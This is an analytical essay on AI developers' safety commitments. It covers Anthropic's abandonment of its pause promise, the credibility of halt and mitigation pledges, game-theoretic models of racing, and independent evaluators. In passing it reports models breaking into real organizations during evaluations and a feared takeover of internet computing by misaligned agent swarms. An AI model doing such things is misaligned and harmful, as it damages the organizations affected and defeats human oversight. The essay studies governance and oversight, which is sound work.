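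Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone in the current political climate would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He expects some companies close to the frontier to treat the pause as an opportunity. He also thinks the leading company can most credibly propose a joint slowdown, so a company that falls behind loses influence over one. He does not permanently rule out pausing alone, and he has a private document on the circumstances that might call for it, but he has little confidence that anyone could write those circumstances into a rule.

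Nobody has tested either prediction, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". One commenter also objects that Karnofsky treats political will as beyond anyone's control, when the heads of AI companies help to create it by telling the public whether a pause is possible. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing for it harder than it has. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", though another commenter wished he had said so earlier in his very long post.

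Although Habryka accuses Anthropic, his view partly supports the company. He would like it to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. But he thinks stopping because of the policy would look like an accident, as though Anthropic had made a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

### Security that one company cannot reach

Anthropic's third premise concerns the safeguards that would have ended a pause. The old policy had little detail on the levels above ASL-3, but staff generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in that time without pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so heavily that the effect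 would be the same as a pause.

He contrasts this with the work on ASL-3, where the policy set a target that was hard but possible. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on weapons questions better than they would have without it. Many teams had to cooperate, including those that ran the production systems and those that handled complaints from customers the classifiers had wrongly blocked, and a public goal gave them a common reason to do so. The urgency disappeared with the next level. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement never applied.

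Karnofsky's account is good evidence about Anthropic's motivation because he was there, but it is a weaker argument against pausing. A promise to stop until safeguards exist matters mainly when the safeguards are late, so an expected delay of years is the case the promise was written for. A long pause is pointless only if others would carry on regardless, so Karnofsky's argument also depends on that premise.

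The evidence that such security is out of reach is also uneven. Karnofsky quotes RAND's statement that its level 5 is "currently not possible", but Anthropic moved roughly level 4 into its industry recommendations. Williams and Freund identify that level with the old ASL-4 security standard. RAND's statement does not show that level 4 is also out of reach for a company in a hurry, though it may be.

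### Thresholds that nobody could see clearly

The last premise is that capability thresholds turned out to be blurred. In 2023 Karnofsky and others imagined that a company would cross a fairly clear line, say openly that its models were dangerous and call for government action. Anthropic instead found a wide "grey zone", in which it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but still has no convincing evidence that it is high. Anthropic was still in this zone for biological weapons nine months after it activated the ASL-3 protections.

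Similarly, on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It admitted that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. The new policy omitted that threshold. Karnofsky describes "enormous" pressure to find that models lacked such abilities, though he does not think Anthropic's judgments were unreasonable.

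When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, there is strong reason to doubt that a pause would persuade outsiders, since the company could not prove the danger. But a pause might still be necessary, because a cautious rule would require stopping until somebody can tell. One of the commenters regrets the change on these grounds, arguing that the industry had an example to live up to while at least one company was committed to showing that its risks were low. Without such a company, the commenter argues, releasing models on inconclusive evidence becomes standard practice.

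### Trust, imitation and two verdicts

Karnofsky also assumes that admitting all this would do little harm, since he does not believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly.

OpenAI has since provided a partial counterexample. It kept its halt clause, and in August 2026 it stopped the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. The pause was limited and lasted weeks, so Karnofsky could fairly say it was not significant, but the threshold did change what the company did.

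Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic when they weaken their own promises, without also adopting its new reports. Meta removed "stop development" from its framework six weeks later. It gave no reason, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's example influenced the change.

The two longest outside assessments agree on more than their tone suggests. One is by Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organization GovAI but in their own names. They began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They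 prefer the last option, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. But they think it could have offered more in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. They conclude that whether the change does good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

thezvi also prefers an open retreat to a silent one, and he thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. He still holds that it broke one. People had relied on the policy, he argues, and a company that makes a promise it was never going to keep should pay for that even if dropping it is right. He sees a pattern, because many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it then did. He also rejects the idea that the old exception already permitted what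 the new policy permits. The exception let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor across a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first. This is his best point, and the argument about collective action does not fully answer it. A company that is ahead cannot say that the danger already exists, only that it soon will.

### What Anthropic has done without the promise

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, although its written policy did not require this. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which may have been the concern. For biological weapons, it calls for classifiers and other protections, not for withholding a model from the public. For models that might commit sabotage, it calls for reporting on them. Anthropic promises to delay a release only if a model reaches its threshold for automated AI research and certain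 conditions concerning competitors are met. It does not appear to have declared that any model has reached that threshold.

The old policy might not have required the restriction either, since version 2.2 mentioned cyber operations only as a capability under assessment and did not attach a pause to it. Anthropic held back the model although no rule required it to, so the case does not show what the company lost by dropping the promise.

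Anthropic came closer to a pause in the summer. On 31 August it disclosed, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had revealed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

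No threshold in the policy required these steps. The closest provision is a sentence Anthropic added in April, after readers asked for clarification, saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where its specific commitments do not apply. That sentence fits what happened in the summer quite well, but Anthropic would also have complied if it had strongly considered a pause and decided against it. If Anthropic's safeguards change or fall short of what it described in a Risk Report, the policy does require it to disclose any noteworthy difference, usually in the next report.

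These pauses, like most of OpenAI's that year, came after something had visibly gone wrong. Karnofsky can cite them as evidence that a company without a pause commitment will still pause when it sees a good reason. thezvi set a stricter test in April, when he promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Anthropic's few weeks without some of its training environments probably don't meet that test.

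## Which kind of commitment is more credible?

People who call a safety commitment credible may mean that the developer will keep it, or that keeping it would make the risk acceptable. Halting is hard for a company, so one under pressure may well break a promise to do it. If the company kept the promise, though, it would avoid most of the danger of further training or release, and would mainly have to guard the weights it already had. A promise to deploy with mitigations is easier to keep, but it protects people only as well as the safeguards work.

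A commitment to deploy with mitigations is also easier to keep because the company itself judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, so it can hardly break its word.

### Why companies break promises they meant

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by limiting their own choices. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so doesn't prove it, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him with a loss, so the seller has reason to believe him. The bet works because it sets an exact limit, the seller can see it, and the buyer can't cancel it. An AI developer's commitment doesn't meet the last condition if the developer can rewrite its own safety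 framework.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a promise can be sensible to make but not worth keeping later. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people build anyway, the government will prefer protecting the houses to letting them flood. People expect this, so they build, and the announcement fails even if the government meant it.

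Promises to halt have the same weakness. They are partly meant to make a company finish its safeguards early. If engineers expect management to launch anyway, they have less reason to hurry. The company is then more likely to reach the threshold without safeguards, which is when halting would hurt it most.

Suppose a company's tests show, three weeks before a launch, that its new model has crossed a threshold at which it promised to halt. The company has already enjoyed the benefits of the promise, such as goodwill from lawmakers and job applicants. If it now considers only its own interests, it will keep the promise when

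$$qP + h > K$$

Here $K$ is the cost of the halt, $P$ is the penalty if outsiders learn of a breach, $q$ is the chance that they learn of it, and $h$ is the expected loss to the company itself that the halt would prevent.

Suppose each month of delay costs 30, the penalty is 100 and $h$ is 20. If the safeguards need six months, the halt costs 180, and the company breaks its promise even if outsiders are certain to find out. If they need three months, the halt costs 90, and the company keeps its promise if outsiders are certain to find out but breaks it if the chance is only 50%.

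A company that promised to deploy with mitigations faces a much easier choice than one that promised to halt, provided its safeguards are ready. If the safeguards cost 10 and would prevent 15 of the company's own expected losses, it will use them even without the threat of an outside penalty. If they aren't ready, it also has to delay the launch, but it can keep training. Both companies will then be tempted to declare unfinished safeguards sufficient.

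### What happens after a broken promise

Suppose halting would remove all of the risk and safeguards would remove 60% of it, but a company has a 30% chance of keeping a promise to halt and a 90% chance of keeping a promise to apply safeguards. If a broken promise leaves no protection, the promise to halt removes 30% of the risk on average and the promise of safeguards removes 54%.

But a company that breaks a promise to halt would probably still use some safeguards. If it falls back on ones that remove 60% of the risk, the promise to halt does better, removing

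$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 72\%$$

The company might instead avoid the halt by denying that the model has crossed the threshold, which would leave it little reason to add safeguards. If its fallback removes only 20% of the risk, the total risk reduction drops to 44%. In this example, the promise to halt is better as long as the fallback removes more than about 34% of the risk. Openly breaking the promise but adding decent safeguards therefore does much less harm than quietly evading it through a convenient reading of the test results.

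### Six tests of a promise

| Test | Halt commitment | Mitigated deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Falls due on a test result that outsiders may never see | Falls due at launch, which is public, but "sufficient" is a matter of judgement |
| Observable breach | Visible inside the company, rarely outside it | Outsiders can find weak safeguards, but can seldom prove a breach |
| Cost of keeping it | High, and unpredictable if nobody knows how to build the safeguards | Usually modest if the safeguards are ready |
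| Who decides | Usually executives | Usually executives |
| Ease of changing the text | Easy, but readers notice | Easy, and the company can relax its standard without editing the text |
| Penalty for breach | Mostly bad publicity | Mostly bad publicity, and less of it because a breach is harder to prove |

Vague triggers weaken both kinds of promise. Meta formerly promised to stop for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but did not specify whether a model would count if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon, a question raised in Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it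 would accept. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

A halt is hard for outsiders to verify, even though a training run either continues or stops, because the run takes place inside the company. Someone watching a data centre's power use could not easily tell a forbidden run from ordinary work for customers, and might not know that the model had crossed a threshold. The public learned of OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 from OpenAI, and only after it had ended.

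Testing finished models doesn't solve this problem. Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Testing at that stage would also be too late to catch a company that had trained through a promised halt. Apollo works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

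Once a company releases a model, outsiders can at least test its safeguards by attacking them. A successful attack shows that a safeguard is weak, but it usually doesn't show that the company broke its promise, because most companies never said how much failure they would accept.

Executives usually make the final decision under both approaches. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing. Nine scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead, so most have a procedure. Few have anyone independent who could use it against management's wishes. Most scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and most also scored zero for internal audit.

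Companies can also change their promises. All twelve policies in METR's comparison allow for updates, which is reasonable in a young field, but the changes often favour the company. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" do so, and had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with an unnamed "governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they caution that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

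A promise to halt has an advantage because it is easier to notice when a company weakens it. When Meta removed "stop development" from its policy, anyone could compare the two versions and see the change. A company that promises mitigations instead may be able to lower its standard for sufficient safeguards without changing the text.

The penalty for breaking either promise is weak. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy complained that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its safety promises. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what would count as a violation remains unclear.

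### What outside assessments have found

The study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best parts of the twelve frameworks would score 51%, so most companies could promise much more than they do by borrowing from the others.

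However, the study scored companies' written policies rather than their actions. Anthropic's top score was for a policy that included a commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped before the researchers had finished. On 24 of the criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. One explanation given in the study is that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to carry out their promises, so they can publish ambitious ones at little risk.

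The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their written commitments. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

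| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute grouped together quite different changes, since OpenAI loosened its halt clause while Anthropic gave up its commitment. The reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June 2026, so they could not consider what OpenAI did with Astra that August.

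The grades reflect a particular point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. The Index is therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether a company with a C is safe enough.

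In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI companies had kept eight commitments that the US government had obtained from them since 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the public statements of 16 companies for evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%.

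The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But the public can't tell a secretive company from a negligent one, and it also couldn't tell whether a company had halted development in private.

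None of these studies tested whether companies keep a promise to halt. The White House commitments mostly covered less demanding measures, such as testing models and sharing information. There is very little direct evidence. Anthropic and Meta withdrew their promises before they had to choose between halting a model and breaking their word, and OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. Companies have been more willing to add safeguards, sometimes before they were sure a model needed them. The theory predicts this when a promise is easy to keep, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

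### Is a promise worth having if the company will probably break it?

A promise to halt can influence a company even if the company might break it, because breaking it is embarrassing and employees and journalists can quote it. Anthropic spent a year changing its promise and had to explain itself at length, and the Future of Life Institute still recommends that it reverse the decision. If Anthropic had never made the promise, it could have reached the same position without explaining anything.

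So far, though, the penalty for dropping a promise to pause looks small. Anthropic and Meta had both dropped theirs by the time the Index's reviewers graded the companies. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place, while Meta rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth. The Index covers much more than promises to pause, so a company can make up for dropping one in other areas. Still, a third company considering the same move could reasonably expect to withstand the criticism.

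Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Lawmakers who believe the commitment may then put off rules they would otherwise have passed, and researchers who believe it may take jobs they would otherwise have refused.

An unreliable promise to halt does more harm the more people overestimate the chance that the company will keep it. If a government puts that chance at 80% when it is really 20%, it will prepare too little for the possibility that the company continues. If the government correctly puts the chance at 20%, the promise doesn't mislead it and may still do some good. Anthropic's old commitment was harmful in this respect because some Anthropic staff described it as firm while the company remained free to rewrite it.

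Promises to mitigate can also mislead, because readers may assume that somebody has defined a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But critics can exaggerate how far companies have weakened their commitments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the Index's reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all still require safeguards before they release a dangerous model, though they judge those safeguards themselves.

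On balance, a promise to halt is worth including in a policy even if the company may not keep it, as long as the company states plainly what would make it continue. If a company already expects to continue, it should say so instead of promising to halt.

### How developers could make their promises harder to break

Publishing the triggers would make a promise more precise, somewhat like the exact price in Schelling's bet. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. The Future of Life Institute likewise wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The usual objection is that tests go out of date, which is partly why Anthropic stopped fixing them in advance. A company could avoid this problem by publishing the tests and the trigger scores before each large training run, for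 that run only. It would also have to state how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule, which OpenAI had not done when it tested Astra.

Advance notice would make a promise harder to cancel. If a weaker policy took effect only after six months and never applied to a model already in training, a company that crossed a threshold three weeks before launch could not avoid its commitment by rewriting the policy. Improvements could still take effect immediately, although someone would have to judge which changes were improvements. Stelling and colleagues suggest a more modest step, a log explaining each change, and they credit Anthropic with publicly explaining its 2026 rewrite.

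The judge could be a committee of the board or an outside body. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an independent board committee to receive reports from internal and external assessors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. But a committee that only receives reports has no power to halt development or deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. Directors also face commercial pressure, but they are usually less attached to a particular launch date than the people who have spent months working towards it.

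Embedded evaluators would mainly raise $q$, the chance that outsiders learn of a breach. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block what they publish, though it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

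These terms are a clear advance on the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, none of which included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A team with this much access could probably tell whether Anthropic had restarted a run it claimed to have paused, but could not order the company to stop.

Some evaluators have less freedom than others. METR was the only one in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and UA.News reports that evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish. Commercial ties can also discourage criticism. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess or depend on them financially. Yet its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have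 a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the assessment. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on the money, but it has reason not to upset a partner. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Embedded evaluation is itself a voluntary promise, and a company can choose which version of it to honour. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible, but thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access.

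## How does each approach affect competition between developers?

A company that halts alone pays for the delay and may also lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on. A company that adds safeguards can usually stay in the market. Competition therefore makes a promise to halt harder to keep than a promise to mitigate. A simple game theory example with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

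### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each have a model that has crossed a threshold. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to halt or to proceed without safeguards. Three things determine how well they do:

- Each developer that proceeds creates a risk that costs both of them 3.
- Halting costs the developer that halts 1.
- If only one of them halts, it loses 4 in market position and its rival gains 4.

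If both developers proceed, each bears the risk from both models and ends at −6. If both halt, each ends at −1. If only one halts, it loses 1 from halting, 3 from the risk posed by its rival's model and 4 from its lost competitive position, so it ends at −8, while its rival ends at +1.

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. If its rival proceeds, a developer's payoff is −6 for proceeding and −8 for halting. If its rival halts, the payoffs are +1 and −1. Both therefore proceed and get −6 each, although both would prefer the −1 they would each get if both halted.

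Now suppose each developer can also deploy with mitigations that cost it 1 and cut its model's risk to each party from 3 to 1. The mitigations don't slow it down, so it keeps its market position. In the table, A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B proceeds unprotected | B mitigates | B halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A proceeds unprotected** | −6, −6 | −4, −5 | +1, −8 |
| **A mitigates** | −5, −4 | −3, −3 | +2, −6 |
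| **A halts** | −8, +1 | −6, +2 | −1, −1 |

Mitigating is now A's best choice whatever B does, because it lowers A's payoff by 1 but prevents A from losing 2. A therefore needs no promise from B. Both developers mitigate and end at −3, which is much better than −6 but still worse than a joint halt.

This no longer holds once mitigations cost a developer more than 2. The developer bears the whole cost but gets only half the benefit, since its safeguards also spare its rival a loss of 2. At any cost between 2 and 4, both would be better off if both mitigated, but each would rather leave it to the other. If mitigations cost 3, for example, each developer ends at −5 when both mitigate, but either could improve to −4 by dropping its own mitigations. Security against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought might require a pause of years, may be a real example.

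A joint halt isn't always the best outcome. If mitigations lowered each developer's payoff by only 0.5 and left a risk of 0.1 from each model, two developers that both mitigated would each end at −0.7, compared with −1 if both halted.

### Where the game is too simple

In the game, the developers are equals and choose once, at the same time. It leaves out customers, who lose when a useful model arrives late, and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A company that bears only a small part of the harm would count the risk as less than 3, and a lower mitigation cost would be enough to make it give up on mitigations.

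The game also assumes that risks add up, so one developer's safeguards reduce the total risk regardless of what the other does. This is roughly right for models that might escape or sabotage their developers' work, because each model is a separate source of danger. It is less accurate for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, and another developer's safeguards may achieve little.

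Suppose instead that each developer faces a risk of 6 if either model is unprotected and 2 if both have mitigations. A developer that proceeds without mitigations gets −6 whatever its rival does. A developer that mitigates gets −3 if its rival also mitigates and −7 if its rival doesn't. Each developer now does best by copying the other, so they could both mitigate or both proceed unprotected, depending on what each expects its rival to do.

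A large lead makes halting cheaper. Let $m$ be the market position that a developer loses by halting alone. Against a rival that mitigates, halting gives $-(2 + m)$ and mitigating gives −3, so halting is better when

$$m < 1$$

A two-month halt would erase a developer's two-week lead but might make almost no difference to a two-year lead.

Developers also face each other again with every generation of models, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Suppose both halt at every threshold until one of them cheats, and then both go back to mitigated deployment for good. The cheat gets +2 once and −3 in every later round, instead of −1 each time. If $\delta$ is the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one, the agreement holds when

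$$\frac{-1}{1-\delta} \geq 2 - \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq 0.6$$

Without mitigations to fall back on, the developers would return to −6, and a $\delta$ of about 0.29 would be enough to sustain a joint halt. Good safeguards make the halt harder to sustain because developers have less to fear if the agreement collapses.

Secrecy has the same effect. If a developer could cheat for two rounds before anyone noticed, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.77. If one round of cheating could win the race outright, nobody would have a chance to punish it.

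### Races, cooperation and coordinated pauses

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled AI development as a race with one winner. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity between teams, $e$. When $e$ is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

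If two teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level of

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in skill, as long as the lead is no larger than $e$. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%.

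In their model of a race to build AI, Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can too, because teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. This result weighs against having developers publish what their AI systems can do. But the teams in the race model cannot make agreements, so the result doesn't weigh against having evaluators check whether companies are keeping one.

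Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined agreements in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and all five have a counterpart in the game:

- **High trust.** Each company expects the other to cooperate.
- **Shared upside.** Both gain from cooperating, as when a joint halt gives −1 instead of −3.
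- **Low exposure.** A company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. A lone halt fails this condition badly, at −6 or −8.
- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by cheating a rival that cooperates. Here it gains 3, moving from −1 to +2.
- **Shared downside.** Both suffer if neither cooperates.

A common standard for safeguards meets these conditions more easily than a joint halt, because a company that follows the standard stays in business even if no other company follows it. Askell and her co-authors suggested correcting false beliefs about rivals, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards.

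*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a joint halt. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed the tests, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would then study the capability, put precautions in place and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

Under coordinated pausing, other developers also pause when one company reports a dangerous result. Reporting therefore doesn't put that company behind its rivals, and it has less reason to explain the result away. A company that is already behind might even welcome such a result. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize the scheme: public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a law. They thought the scheme was promising but saw competition law as one of the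 main obstacles.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some developers adjust their own requirements based on what their competitors do. The table lists the main clauses. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer does | Likely pull on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards but must remain more protective than the rival | Down, towards the least careful rival |
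| Google DeepMind, remaining risk of misuse | Other public models have similar abilities | Takes their abilities and safeguards into account | Down, if rivals are careless |
| Anthropic, in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Up, while the lead lasts |
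| Anthropic, careful competitors | Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | Matches or exceeds their protection, and delays if necessary | Up, if every competitor is careful |
| Anthropic, a better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a much better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Up, gradually |

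OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model could raise the risk to the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. To use the clause, OpenAI must share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. The rival could not then use a similar clause to drop below 4, because OpenAI would still be more protective. So two companies can't keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But if a newcomer released an equally dangerous model with protection at 1, both could drop to 2.

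The main limit on dropping safeguards in response to a rival is OpenAI's condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI doesn't distinguish here between safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment. It could reasonably drop a misuse safeguard that a rival's model had made useless, but it should not drop a misalignment safeguard on the same grounds, because another company's dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer.

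Anthropic promises to delay when it is well ahead and would lose little by stopping, or when all its relevant competitors are careful and won't take advantage of the delay. It makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the situation with the worst outcome in the game.

Even the promised delays may seldom apply. US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei acknowledged in an essay reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Anthropic doesn't define a "significant lead". A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic were four months ahead and stopped completely, a rival that kept up its pace would catch up in four months. The condition that *all* competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance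 that all four met it would be about 41%.

Still, promises to match a careful competitor are useful where safeguards work only if everyone has them. They reassure the competitor that its effort won't be wasted, as long as each company can see what the other is doing. Meta's 2026 baseline excludes general-purpose AI, so careless rivals no longer affect its ratings.

### From pausing alone to pacing together

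*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. It was published on 12 September 2026, seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Amodei argued that a slowdown was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power.

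Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He would let training continue, but he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

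He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds that commitment credible because Anthropic gives up money, secrecy and freedom of action, but points out that the other two steps also bind its competitors. That is accurate, but it is a weak objection if Amodei is right that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because players escape one by binding each other. The evaluators would also help by shortening the time in which a company could cheat unnoticed.

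Altman replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Agreeing to the general idea was easy, since nobody had yet proposed a number.

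On 30 November, Amodei became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. As WPXI quotes him, pacing would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every developer covered by the law. The two positions are consistent if Amodei objected only to halting unilaterally.

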